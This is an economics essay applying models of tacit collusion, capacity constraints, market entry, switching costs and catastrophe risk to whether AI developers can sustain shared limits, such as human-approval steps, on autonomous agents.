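Fabra takes capacity as given, whereas developers decide how much computing power to buy. In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006), two firms first choose their capacity and then compete on price through a repeating cycle of demand. Which pattern appears depends on the cost of capacity.

If capacity is expensive, the firms buy little of it. This limits both what either can gain by cheating at the peak and how severely the other can punish it there. At the same level of demand, prices are then generally lower when demand is rising than when it is falling, the reverse of Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. If capacity is cheap, the firms hold spare capacity as a threat against cheating, and Haltiwanger and Harrington's result usually holds. At intermediate costs, the pattern can change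 within a cycle. In one numerical example, prices were lower in the rising phase when demand was high, but lower in the falling phase when demand was low.

Expensive capacity also made full collusion harder overall. In the examples, full collusion required a discount factor of about 0.64 at the lowest capacity cost and about 0.94 at very high costs.

Knittel and Lepore show that the results still hold when firms can change their capacity later, provided the change takes time and its fixed cost is high enough. Computing power seems to meet both conditions, since chips are expensive and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. That would put developers closer to the case in which growth makes restraint harder.

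AI developers, however, expect to have much more computing power as demand grows. Suppose the two firms in the example have 60 units each today but will have 90 each by the time demand reaches 110. Cheating today still gains 20. But a rival with 90 units would later leave the cheater 20 buyers, so the cheater would lose 35 per period instead of 5. This lowers the threshold before the rise in demand from 0.80 to 0.36, which is below the threshold with ample capacity throughout. A shortage that everyone expects to end soon can therefore help sustain restraint, because firms have little spare capacity to cheat with now and will have much more to punish cheating with later.

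### The shortage in late 2026

The companies that rent out chips describe a severe shortage. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, told investors that it could rent out its computing power "several times over", Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reports. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said that the company had looked for outside capacity to run its models, so that it could use its own chips for training, and found none of any type. He said old H100 chips now rent for more than when they were new. Musk has an interest in overstating demand for something he sells. But SpaceX was also trying to rent chips itself, and higher rents on old chips are stronger evidence of a shortage than a long queue of customers.

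Amazon's chief executive says that the company's cloud capacity is "largely" sold out for 2027 and that customers have already bought a good part of 2028's, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. The claim excludes EC2, Amazon's general service for renting computers. Chips are also in short supply. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that customers have contracted for more than 75 percent of the memory maker Micron's deliveries for fiscal 2027, and that demand for AMD's chips exceeds supply.

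Electricity is another limit on computing power. In September, Oracle invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a company from a contract for reasons beyond its control, after it had trouble securing electricity for a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, attributes the trouble to environmental opposition and regulatory setbacks.

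Companies are spending heavily to relieve the shortage. Mint's *Going to be nuts! Elon Musk warns of massive AI cash crunch* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and will spend about 75 percent more in 2026. S&P Global projects that the United States and Canada will add around 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, compared with about 8 gigawatts in 2026. If that happens, developers are in the favorable case, because their data centers are full now and they will have more capacity to respond to a rival later.

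The extra capacity may not arrive on time. Musk warns that a delay of even a few months between paying for chips and getting them to work reliably would leave the industry hundreds of billions of dollars short. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that capital and politics have replaced equipment and energy as the main obstacles to building. An expected delay weakens restraint even before the data center's planned opening date, because rivals can't threaten to win back customers with chips they don't expect to have. In the example, if the extra 30 units per firm never arrived, the threshold would go back up to 0.80. The developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 could keep its limits only if it expected the extra capacity.

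Supply could also overshoot demand. Sam Altman warns that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from a few large buyers, although he agrees that supply lags behind demand for now. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts have begun to trim their forecasts of AI spending, even as firms that rent out chips say customers are lined up for years. If supply did overshoot, developers with idle data centers would have both the means to punish a deviation from restraint and a strong reason to deviate themselves.

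### Moving computing power to agents

In the capacity models, a firm at full capacity can't gain by cheating because it sells only one product. An AI developer sells several products that run on the same chips. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could move chips from simple chat to agents that work without approval.

Whether this is worth doing depends on what each use earns per unit of computing power. If unattended agents earn no more than chat, a developer with no spare computing power gains nothing by deviating. Approval steps would also cost it very little, because its chips can serve other customers while an agent waits for an answer. A shortage would then help sustain restraint, as Staiger and Wolak's model suggests.

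A developer short of computing power is still tempted to run unattended agents if they earn more per unit than its current uses. To extend the invented example behind the running profits, suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power, all in use and earning 1 each, and unattended agents would earn 2 per unit. Moving 9 units to those agents would raise its sales from 10 to 19. Subtracting the 3 it loses to its agents' mishaps leaves 16, the same D as before, so the developer gains 6 without buying more chips.

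But the punishment is weaker than before. When every developer drops its limits, competition lowers what unattended agents earn, but earnings fall less during a shortage because more customers are waiting. Suppose they fall from 2 to 1.5 per unit. Each developer's sales are then 14.5, and mishaps by both developers' agents cost it 6, so N is 8.5. The critical discount factor rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If earnings stayed at 2, N would be 13, more than the 10 that developers earn when they all hold back, and restraint would not be profitable. A shortage could therefore remove much of the commercial punishment while leaving the temptation intact, a worse combination for restraint than in Fabra's model.

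Developers can also shift computing power from research to customers. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware estimates that $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. Moving a tenth of the research and internal share to customers would increase the capacity for serving them by about a quarter. This option helps a developer that wants to deviate, but it also lets rivals respond if they accept slower work on their next models. Full data centers are therefore less of a constraint on developers with large research programs.

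Unequal capacity makes the problem worse, and Ivaldi and colleagues list it as a factor that hinders collusion. Suppose demand is steady at 110 and two firms split it equally, but one can produce 100 units and the other only 60. The larger firm gains 45 by cheating and loses only 5 per period afterward, so it will keep to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 0.9. The smaller firm gains 5 and loses 45 per period, so it needs a discount factor of only 0.1. The developer with the most spare chips is therefore most likely to break a shared limit, provided it can attract enough customers to use them.

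Some developers depend on rivals for their chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion for capacity over terms that run into 2029. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns that cloud companies might favor their own AI products when they allocate computing power. In principle, a supplier could refuse to renew a developer's contract as punishment for dropping its limits on agents. This would cost the supplier little in a shortage, since other customers would take the chips. But nothing suggests that any supplier would do this, and a supplier could just as easily use the same power against a developer that kept its limits.

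### Signs that capacity binds

The most useful figure would be revenue per unit of computing power for each product, with unattended agents counted separately from chat and from agents that ask for approval. It would show how much a developer with no spare computing power could gain by moving chips from one product to another. Anthropic's average revenue per dollar of computing power rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That average could have risen because customers moved to work that pays Anthropic more, because the models became more efficient, or because Anthropic was still using capacity it had bought in advance, when its business was smaller. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between serving customers and research.

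Falling prices are a reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power always limits how many customers developers can serve. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. A developer with more customers than it can serve has no obvious reason to charge them less. Greater efficiency explains part of the cuts, because a model that needs fewer chips per task can be cheaper even while chips get more expensive. But if Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, it must have thought that OpenAI had enough spare computing power to serve some of Anthropic's customers. Rivals with that much spare computing power could also punish a developer that abandoned restraint on agent autonomy.

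Developers could settle the question by publishing how often they turn customers away or cap their use at busy hours, and how quickly they can move chips from research to paying customers. Until then, outsiders can watch rental prices for old chips. If prices fell while developers were lifting usage caps, the shortage would probably be ending, and expected growth would again favor restraint. If prices kept rising and new data centers kept falling behind schedule, developers would have less reason to fear what their rivals could do to them next year.

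## Whether growth brings in firms that will not hold back

Expected growth gives rivals more to lose by ending their mutual restraint, but only if new firms don't enter and share the larger market. The possibility of such entry helped decide a European merger case.

In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice. It argued that the merged company and two others would jointly dominate the British market for short-haul package holidays, helped by conditions that included slow growth and high barriers to entry. Europe's Court of First Instance overturned the decision in 2002. As Vasconcelos recounts, the court found that the market had grown considerably over the previous decade, that barriers to entry were low, and that smaller operators could step in if the large ones offered too few holidays. The Commission and the court agreed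 that growth hinders collusion and disagreed only about how much the market had grown.

Capuano (2002), in *Demand Growth, Entry and Collusion Sustainability*, lists several mergers in which the Commission took growing demand as a sign that collusion was unlikely, but also one, Castrol/Carless, in which it expected declining demand to push firms to compete on price.

### A newcomer that never cooperates

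Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that collude on price. In each period, a third firm enters with probability e, sells at cost for that period and then leaves. No firm makes a profit in a period when it enters. In other periods, an incumbent gains as much from undercutting its partner as it would without the threat of entry, but it has less future profit to lose. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor of at least 1 / (2 − e). With steady growth, the growth-adjusted discount factor Gδ must be at least this high.

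If the newcomer never enters, the requirement is the usual 0.5. It rises to 0.56 when the chance of entry is 20 percent and to 0.67 when the chance is 50 percent, and it approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. For firms with a discount factor of 0.5, growth of 11 percent per period offsets a 20 percent chance of entry, and growth of 33 percent offsets a 50 percent chance. Growth therefore helps sustain restraint only if it doesn't raise the chance of entry too much.

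### Cheating to keep a newcomer out

In Vasconcelos's model, two incumbents decide how much to produce in a market that grows at a constant rate. A third firm chooses when to enter, and must pay a fixed cost that it can't recover. If the incumbents are colluding when it enters, all three firms split the monopoly profit equally from then on. If any firm cheats, all the firms compete forever.

The table shows what each firm earns per period, on a scale where the monopoly profit is 144:

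| | Two firms in the market | Three firms in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if all collude | 72 | 48 |
| A firm that cheats alone | 81 | 64 |
| Each firm, if all compete | 64 | 36 |

Once the third firm has entered, collusion requires a Gδ of at least about 0.57, as it does for any three firms that choose quantities. The problem arises before the third firm enters, because each incumbent would earn more by competing with one rival (64) than by colluding with two (48).

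It can arrange this by cheating, because cheating delays entry. The newcomer postpones the entry cost by waiting, but loses the profit it could have made in the meantime. It enters once a period's profit is at least as large as the saving from waiting one more period. If it expects to compete instead of collude, its profit will be 36 instead of 48 for a given market size, so it waits until the market is a third larger. In a market growing by 10 percent per period, that takes at least three periods.

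Suppose entry is due next period, cheating would delay it by two periods, and Gδ is 0.7. Measured against the current size of the market, an incumbent that keeps colluding can look forward to

48 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + …) = 112.

An incumbent that cheats gets two periods of competition with one rival, followed by competition with two:

64 × (0.7 + 0.49) + 36 × (0.343 + 0.2401 + …) ≈ 117.

The cheater earns 81 today instead of 72, and more in the future too. The threat of competition therefore doesn't deter it, and the incumbents can't collude even slightly in the period before entry. Because they foresee this, they have no future collusion to lose by cheating in the period before that, so collusion fails in every earlier period as well. Yet the same firms could have colluded with the newcomer, since 0.7 is above the required 0.57.

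How bad this gets depends on the length of the delay. These figures follow from the profits in Vasconcelos's model:

| Periods by which cheating delays entry | Gδ below which incumbents can't collude at all before entry | Gδ they need for full collusion before entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Extremely fast growth makes collusion sustainable again because it raises Gδ and shortens the delay in entry that cheating causes. A market growing by 40 percent per period becomes a third larger in less than one period, so cheating delays entry by at most one period. The incumbents then need a discount factor of about 0.50 to collude fully before entry. At 10 percent growth they need at least 0.78, although 0.52 would be enough once the newcomer had joined.

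Vasconcelos assumes longer delays than these. He counts the newcomer's later entry date from the moment of cheating, as though the market restarted at its original size. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2015), in *Sustaining collusion in markets with entry driven by balanced growth*, count it from the start of the market, which seems more reasonable because cheating doesn't undo the market's past growth. In Vasconcelos's numerical example, collusion fails before entry over a much wider range of growth rates and discount factors than the range in which it always holds. Shorter delays would narrow the range of failure but not eliminate it.

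The 2015 paper also covers markets where growth slows. Suppose the market levels off at a size that could support a third firm if all three colluded but not if they competed. An incumbent that cheats then keeps the newcomer out permanently and earns 64 per period instead of 48, so it will not collude, however patient it is. With little growth, therefore, nobody enters and the two incumbents collude. With a lot of growth, the newcomer enters whatever the incumbents do, and collusion can hold. With moderate growth, collusion can fail because cheating keeps the newcomer out.

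A developer of agents could reason in the same way, so an expected entrant can end restraint before it has sold anything. Suppose two developers require approval for payments, and a start-up is preparing an agent that pays without asking. If one of the developers drops its approval step first, it immediately takes sales from the other. The start-up also loses its selling point and may postpone its launch or give it up.

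### Why harsher punishments reverse the result

Capuano reaches a more hopeful conclusion about markets where firms compete on price. A newcomer enters only if it expects all three firms to collude, because a price war would eliminate the profits that attracted it and leave it unable to recover its entry cost.

In a market growing by 20 percent, two price-setting firms can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.42, while three firms need at least 0.56. If the discount factor is 0.5, the two incumbents can collude and no third firm enters, because its entry would start a price war and it would lose its investment. If the discount factor is 0.6, a third firm enters and all three collude, so collusion survives in both cases.

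For firms that compete on price, restraint is harder to sustain after entry than just before it. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) calculates that Gδ has to reach 0.60 just before entry and 0.67 afterward. Vasconcelos's objection that Capuano checks the incumbents' temptation only in the first period, although it is greatest just before entry, therefore does not matter for these firms.

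They find that collusion is also easier to sustain before entry than after when firms choose quantities, provided the punishment is severe enough. After someone cheats, the firms produce so much for one period that the price falls to zero, and the cheater also pays the others. Then they go back to colluding. The firms set the payment so that the cheater's losses cancel all its later profits, so it gains nothing by delaying entry. Collusion then requires a Gδ of at least 0.16 before entry and 0.25 after. If the firms instead respond to cheating by going back to competing, collusion after entry requires 0.57.

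Real cartels may not gain much from such severe punishment. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues cite a study of international cartels by Levenstein and Suslow. It found that a third of the cartels compensated members who sold less than their allocation, and that cartels that retaliated against cheaters were significantly more likely to break up.

Agent developers seem to have only the mild punishment available. When a rival drops its limits, the others can drop theirs, but everyone still earns something afterward (6 per period in the running example). To take away all of a deviator's future profit, they would have to sell unattended agents at a loss, which would put even more of those agents into use. The pessimistic version of the entry model therefore fits developers better than the optimistic one.

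### Evidence from other industries

Growth does seem to attract entrants. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues mention a 1994 survey by Siegfried and Evans that reports several studies with this finding.

The evidence is much less clear on whether growing industries have more or less collusion. Dick (1996) found that Webb-Pomerene cartels, associations of American exporters that a 1918 law exempts from antitrust rules, were more common in growing industries. But Asch and Seneca (1975) found that collusion was more frequent among firms whose sales grew slowly. Symeonidis (2003) found that collusion was most likely in markets with moderate growth, and less likely in markets that were stagnant, declining or growing rapidly.

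The first two results may not contradict each other. Dick's exporters could cooperate openly, so the fear of being caught and the need to guess what rivals intend had little bearing on his evidence. In Asch and Seneca's study, collusion could have caused the slow growth, since firms that raise prices together sell less. Symeonidis's result is the most worrying for developers of agents, because their market is growing rapidly.

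Symeonidis's finding is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In the 2015 model, collusion can fail at intermediate growth but survive at slower or faster growth, whereas he found the most collusion at intermediate growth. The two could still agree if what he called rapid growth was only intermediate in the model, since few industries grow fast enough for cheating to have no effect on when newcomers arrive. A market that doubled every year would then lie outside the range of his evidence. But it is at least as likely that the model omits something important about fast-growing industries, such as frequent new products or customers who haven't settled on a supplier.

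### How much growth each extra firm requires

Suppose the newcomers do enter and are willing to cooperate. Each one still raises the Gδ that price-setting firms need, which is 1 − 1/n for n identical firms. With a discount factor of 0.6, the growth they need is as follows:

| Number of firms | Gδ needed | Growth needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | None (the market can shrink by 17 percent) |
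| 3 | 0.67 | 11 percent |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25 percent |
| 6 | 0.83 | 39 percent |
| 10 | 0.90 | 50 percent |
| 30 | 0.97 | 61 percent |

Growth makes collusion easier to sustain, but it can also attract new firms, which make collusion harder. In a market growing by 30 percent, four of these firms could collude but five couldn't, so a fifth firm attracted by growth would end the cooperation that growth had made possible. The first few entrants matter most, because going from two firms to six raises the requirement for collusion far more than going from ten to thirty.

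The formula should count only the developers a given customer would switch between, and that number differs from one use to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 prominent agents, but they don't all compete for the same customers. A company that wants an agent to write software doesn't consider one that books travel. Agent developers also can't win every customer with a small price cut, so six developers of coding agents would probably need less than 39 percent growth to sustain restraint, though still more than three developers would need.

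### When the leader changes

Newcomers may also replace the firms that were holding back. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion is more difficult in innovative markets. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that an innovation puts the current developers out of business. Each of them then reaches the next period with probability 1 − ρ, so δ becomes (1 − ρ)δ. To cancel this out, growth has to satisfy

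G × (1 − ρ) ≥ 1, or G − 1 ≥ ρ / (1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, the market has to grow by 25 percent per period to give developers the same incentive to hold back as in a flat market with no innovation. The required growth is 11 percent if ρ is 0.1 and 100 percent if ρ is 0.5. The developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64, which already includes a 30 percent chance of leaving the market within a year, needs yearly growth of 43 percent to offset that risk.

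A developer can lose the lead in model quality and stay in business. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent even in the quarter when, by thezvi's account, a strong OpenAI model held it back. If the lead passes among the same few developers, each can expect to regain it.

Frequent changes of leader can still undermine restraint, because they make each developer's good periods temporary. For each developer, leading is a boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's sense, even if the overall market never changes. Suppose that profits in the running example are 50 percent above average for the developer with the best model and 50 percent below average for its rival, and that each is equally likely to lead next period. The leader gains 9 by deviating, because it has more to sell today, but it forfeits only average profits later. The critical discount factor therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.69.

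Restraint is easier to sustain when the same developer usually keeps the lead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of staying ahead each year, the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 would lose slightly more than the 9 it would gain by dropping its limits, so it keeps them. If each new release is equally likely to put either developer in front, it would lose only 7, so it drops them. A new best model every few months therefore does little harm if it usually comes from the same company, but a good deal if nobody can predict which company will release it.

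### Whether outsiders can match the leaders

In most of these models the newcomer joins the cartel because it earns more that way. Vasconcelos also considers a newcomer that stays outside and chooses its most profitable output. The two incumbents can still restrict their own output, but they gain nothing from colluding, because each earns 36, the same as if all three firms competed.

The effect on agents depends on how many customers an outsider can win from developers that hold back. Let a be the extra profit a developer loses to the outsider each period if it keeps its limits rather than dropping them. In the running example, the gain from deviating rises from 6 to 6 + a and the forfeited profit falls from 4 to 4 − a, so the critical discount factor becomes (6 + a) / 10. If a is 2, it is 0.8, and if a is 4, restraint no longer pays at all. In a flat market, an outsider that took just 4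 percent of the profit of the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64 would be enough to end its restraint. If the market and the outsider's effect both grew by 20 percent a year, that developer could tolerate a loss of about 16 percent.

Accidents caused by the outsider's agents don't affect this calculation if they frighten away the same number of customers whatever the other developers do, because they then make everyone poorer without changing anyone's incentive. They would matter if customers responded by seeking out agents that ask for approval, because *a* would then be smaller and could be negative.

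Outsiders can enter the market without a model of their own by building agents on the models that leading developers sell. Many companies do this, and they can decide when their agents ask a person for permission. A developer could therefore keep strict approval steps in its own coding agent while a competitor's agent uses the same model without them. To prevent this, the developer would have to write the limits into its contracts and check that customers followed them, and it would lose some of those customers as a result.

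Other outsiders can use open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and modify. Whoever runs such a model can leave out the approval steps, and no agreement among leading developers can stop them. Capuano's newcomer stays out when it expects no profit, but a price war would not deter firms that give these models away and make their money elsewhere.

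An agent that never asks for approval is only worth having if it usually gets the work right. The further open-weight models lag behind the leaders' models, the stricter the leaders' limits can be without losing customers. If the lag is a year, a customer can choose between today's best agent with approval steps and last year's without them. The customer will stay with the leaders if a year of progress is worth more to it than avoiding the approval steps. As the lag shrinks, the leaders start to lose customers even if their limits are mild.

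Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, which suggests that even a short lag can matter. An open-weight agent that trailed it by three months could work for almost 25 minutes without stopping. Some customers would then have a reason to switch if a shared rule made the leading agents ask for approval every 10 minutes, but not if the rule required approval only every 40 minutes. These figures are only a rough guide to how far behind an outsider would be, because they measure how long people let the agent run, which may be well short of what it could do.

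Even with an equally good model, an outsider couldn't offer as much autonomy on some tasks as on others, because some tasks need a third party's consent. An agent can edit code on a customer's own computer without anyone else's approval, but it can't complete a payment if the bank refuses it. If banks and merchants required proof that a person had authorized each purchase, they would reject payments from an agent that skipped this step. Leading developers could then keep a limit on payments without losing customers to outsiders, however many new firms the market attracted.

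## Whether deviating brings a lasting lead, and what shared danger changes

In the price models, a firm that undercuts its rivals gains for one period. Once they respond, it earns no more than they do. But a developer that drops its limits on agent autonomy might keep an advantage even after its rivals do the same. Customers who have built their work around its agents may stay. Its records of how agents fail at real tasks may help it train better ones, and agents that work unattended in its own laboratory may speed up its research.

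Let N′ be the deviator's own profit per period after its rivals respond. Restraint then holds if

Gδ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N′).

This is the earlier constraint with N′ in place of N. In the running example, sustaining restraint requires a growth-adjusted discount factor Gδ of at least 0.60 if the deviator keeps no advantage, and 0.86 if it keeps enough customers to earn 9. If it earns 10 or more, no value of Gδ sustains restraint.

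Growth gives later periods more weight, so it helps restraint only if C exceeds N′. If N′ is 11, a developer that deviates gains 6 now and another 1 in every later period, and these gains are worth more the faster the market grows. For the developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.64, whose rivals need a year to respond, they are worth 7.8 in a flat market, 9.2 in a market growing by 20 percent a year and 14.2 in one growing by 40 percent.

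Most advantages fade, however. Suppose the deviator earns 11 instead of 6 in the first period after its rivals respond, and a fixed share of that extra 5 survives from each period to the next:

| Share of the advantage that survives each period | Gδ needed | Yearly growth this developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage at any time | 0.60 | None (the market can shrink by 6 percent) |
| 0 percent (it lasts one period) | 0.70 | 11 percent |
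| 50 percent | 0.75 | 18 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.82 | 28 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.86 | 36 percent |
| 100 percent | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

Fast enough growth can outweigh an advantage that fades, but not one that lasts forever.

### How long agent customers stay

Consumers readily switch between AI providers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that paying customers often switch or cancel. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of chat assistants, who used 2.83 assistants on average. Only 17.6 percent used one. This is weak evidence that companies would as readily replace agents they have connected to their accounts, because someone who drops a chat assistant has little to rebuild.

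Businesses spread their spending too. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises running models from three or more families rose from 68 to 81 percent. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for competing models, and found that apps commonly use several models at once and that a new model's usage settles within weeks. Companies that buy through a marketplace probably find switching easier than most.

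GitHub Copilot was the first widely used coding assistant and had 20 million users. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex launched in mid-2025. Within six months, according to the investor Tunguz, Copilot's daily installs had peaked and begun to fall, while the two newcomers together had passed 100,000 installs a day. Installs mostly measure new choices, so many existing users may have stayed with Copilot, but it had lost its advantage in attracting new ones.

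Replacing an agent is harder than replacing a chatbot. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri warns that a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. A pricing agent might cut a price and sell 10,000 units by mistake. The software company 6sense tests each new agent in seven areas, and it limits its use of whatever is hardest to move, such as prompts written around one model's quirks.

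*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on OpenRouter, finds that some groups of early users stay with a model through later updates and find it harder to switch. The first agent that can pay invoices unattended might attract such a group. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that moving work to open-weight models would save about $25 billion a year, and argues that customers forgo the savings partly to avoid the trouble of migrating. But the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek when the price difference was large enough.

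Developers are also trying to make switching harder. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that switching costs are low for the models themselves, so AI laboratories are deliberately building them into the products and services around the models. For example, OpenAI is withdrawing its models from the coding tool Cursor, which removes a leading alternative to its own Codex (IDC, 2026). But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can do most of the migration work themselves. Information that customers can't export, such as a history of interactions that helps train a better model, would still hold them, as would business partners who refuse to move.

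Switching costs have opposite effects on restraint. They help a deviator keep the customers it wins, which raises N′, but also make it harder to win customers from rivals, which lowers D. If D fell from 16 to 13 while N′ rose from 6 to 8, the requirement would be 3 / 5, still 0.60. A fast-growing market weakens the second effect because many buyers have no supplier yet. If D stayed at 16 while N′ rose to 8, the requirement would be 0.75. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes the usual result in economics as "invest then harvest", in which firms compete hard for customers and profit from them once they are locked in.

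Customers can also increase their spending, as Anthropic's have, so a developer that won a few large clients by deviating could earn far more from them later. On balance, the evidence suggests that the advantage fades within a year or two for programming tools and more slowly for agents built into a company's finances. Nobody has measured N′, because nobody has tracked the customers a developer won by loosening approval steps.

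### When a disaster would end everyone's profits

If N′ is above C, a developer might still hold back because it fears what would follow. Suppose that once restraint ends, there is a probability p in each period that a disaster destroys the whole industry's profits permanently. The deviator then has to discount its later profits for the chance that it never receives them, and restraint holds if

C / (1 − Gδ) ≥ D + (1 − p)GδN′ / (1 − (1 − p)Gδ).

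With N′ at 11, nothing sustained restraint before. Now a large enough risk does, and growth makes the necessary risk smaller:

| Yearly market growth | Gδ for the developer with a yearly δ of 0.64 | Lowest yearly risk of disaster at which it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.64 | 20 percent |
| 26 percent | 0.80 | 5.6 percent |
| 41 percent | 0.90 | 1.8 percent |

Growth helps sustain restraint here because a disaster would destroy a more valuable future. The calculation assumes that the market grows even while developers hold back, that restraint removes the danger completely, and that the deviator can't recover from a disaster. A scandal that depressed sales for a year would deter deviation much less.

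Fudenberg and Koh treat this kind of danger in full in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their model of pacing. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. This g is unrelated to the growth factor G.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

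exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0,

where j is its rival. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both race, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow at only g(α − β). The firms discount future profit at rate r and weight it by the probability that no disaster has happened yet.

There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, disaster can occur, and its rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above it. The *effective hazard* is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

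If the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard). Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the condition given earlier.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can also persist. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses progress worth α per unit, and its rival doesn't slow down in return. It will do so only if the danger is greater than this loss. If α is 15 percent a year, β is 5 percent and g is 0.5, the three regions are:

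| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | The firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| 5 to 7.5 percent a year | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above 7.5 percent a year | Pacing is possible, and permanent racing is not |

In the middle region, two firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. With a discount rate of 20 percent and an effective hazard of 6 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 6.25, but a firm can't get the higher value by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5 percent less if it slows until its racing rival catches up than if it keeps racing.

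Executives have described a similar position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange.

The pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to give up its lead by slowing down or pausing while the firm behind races until it catches up. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader prefers to race forever and accept the risk. A developer with a valuable N′ is therefore the hardest to slow down, even when it would lose everything in a disaster.

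In the basic version of the model, each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, so a firm that deviates never profits alone. The model corresponds to a repeated game with extremely short periods, where D hardly matters and the result depends on whether C exceeds N. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, the threat of racing forever can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every later stage.

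Patience matters less than in the price models. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as capabilities pass the safety threshold, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate. If the hazard keeps rising, patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race, which raises the effective hazard and favors pacing. Faster safety progress also favors pacing, because firms that wait for it give up less growth.

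This model fits agents imperfectly. In the model, only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a follower that slows down makes nobody safer. In practice, any unattended agent can cause accidents, so even a small developer's approval steps prevent some harm. Most of those accidents would not end the industry, though, and in the model only a disaster that ends the industry deters firms.

### Growth that restraint would slow

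In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profits grow because capabilities advance, so firms that pace give up some of that growth. The cutoff for pacing, (1 − g)(α − β), rises in proportion to α − β. With g at 0.5, the cutoff is 5 percent a year if racing adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth, and 20 percent if it adds 40. Faster growth from advancing capabilities therefore makes restraint harder.

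The growth factor G in the repeated game describes demand that grows whether or not firms hold back. If both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model also rose at a rate m regardless of what the firms did, the effect would be the same as lowering the discount rate from r to r − m. Outside growth therefore acts like greater patience, favoring pacing if the hazard rises as capabilities get further ahead of safety and leaving the cutoffs unchanged if the hazard is constant.

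Suppose the discount rate is 20 percent, g is 0.5, and the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily during a race. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the slowest rise at which pacing is possible:

| Source of profit growth | Minimum rise in the yearly hazard per year of racing |
|---|---|
| Capabilities alone, 10 percent a year when both race | 0.93 percentage points |
| The same, plus 5 percent a year from outside | 0.67 percentage points |
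| Capabilities alone, 15 percent a year when both race | 1.30 percentage points |

In the last two rows, profits grow by 15 percent a year during a race, but pacing requires almost twice as much danger when all the growth comes from capabilities.

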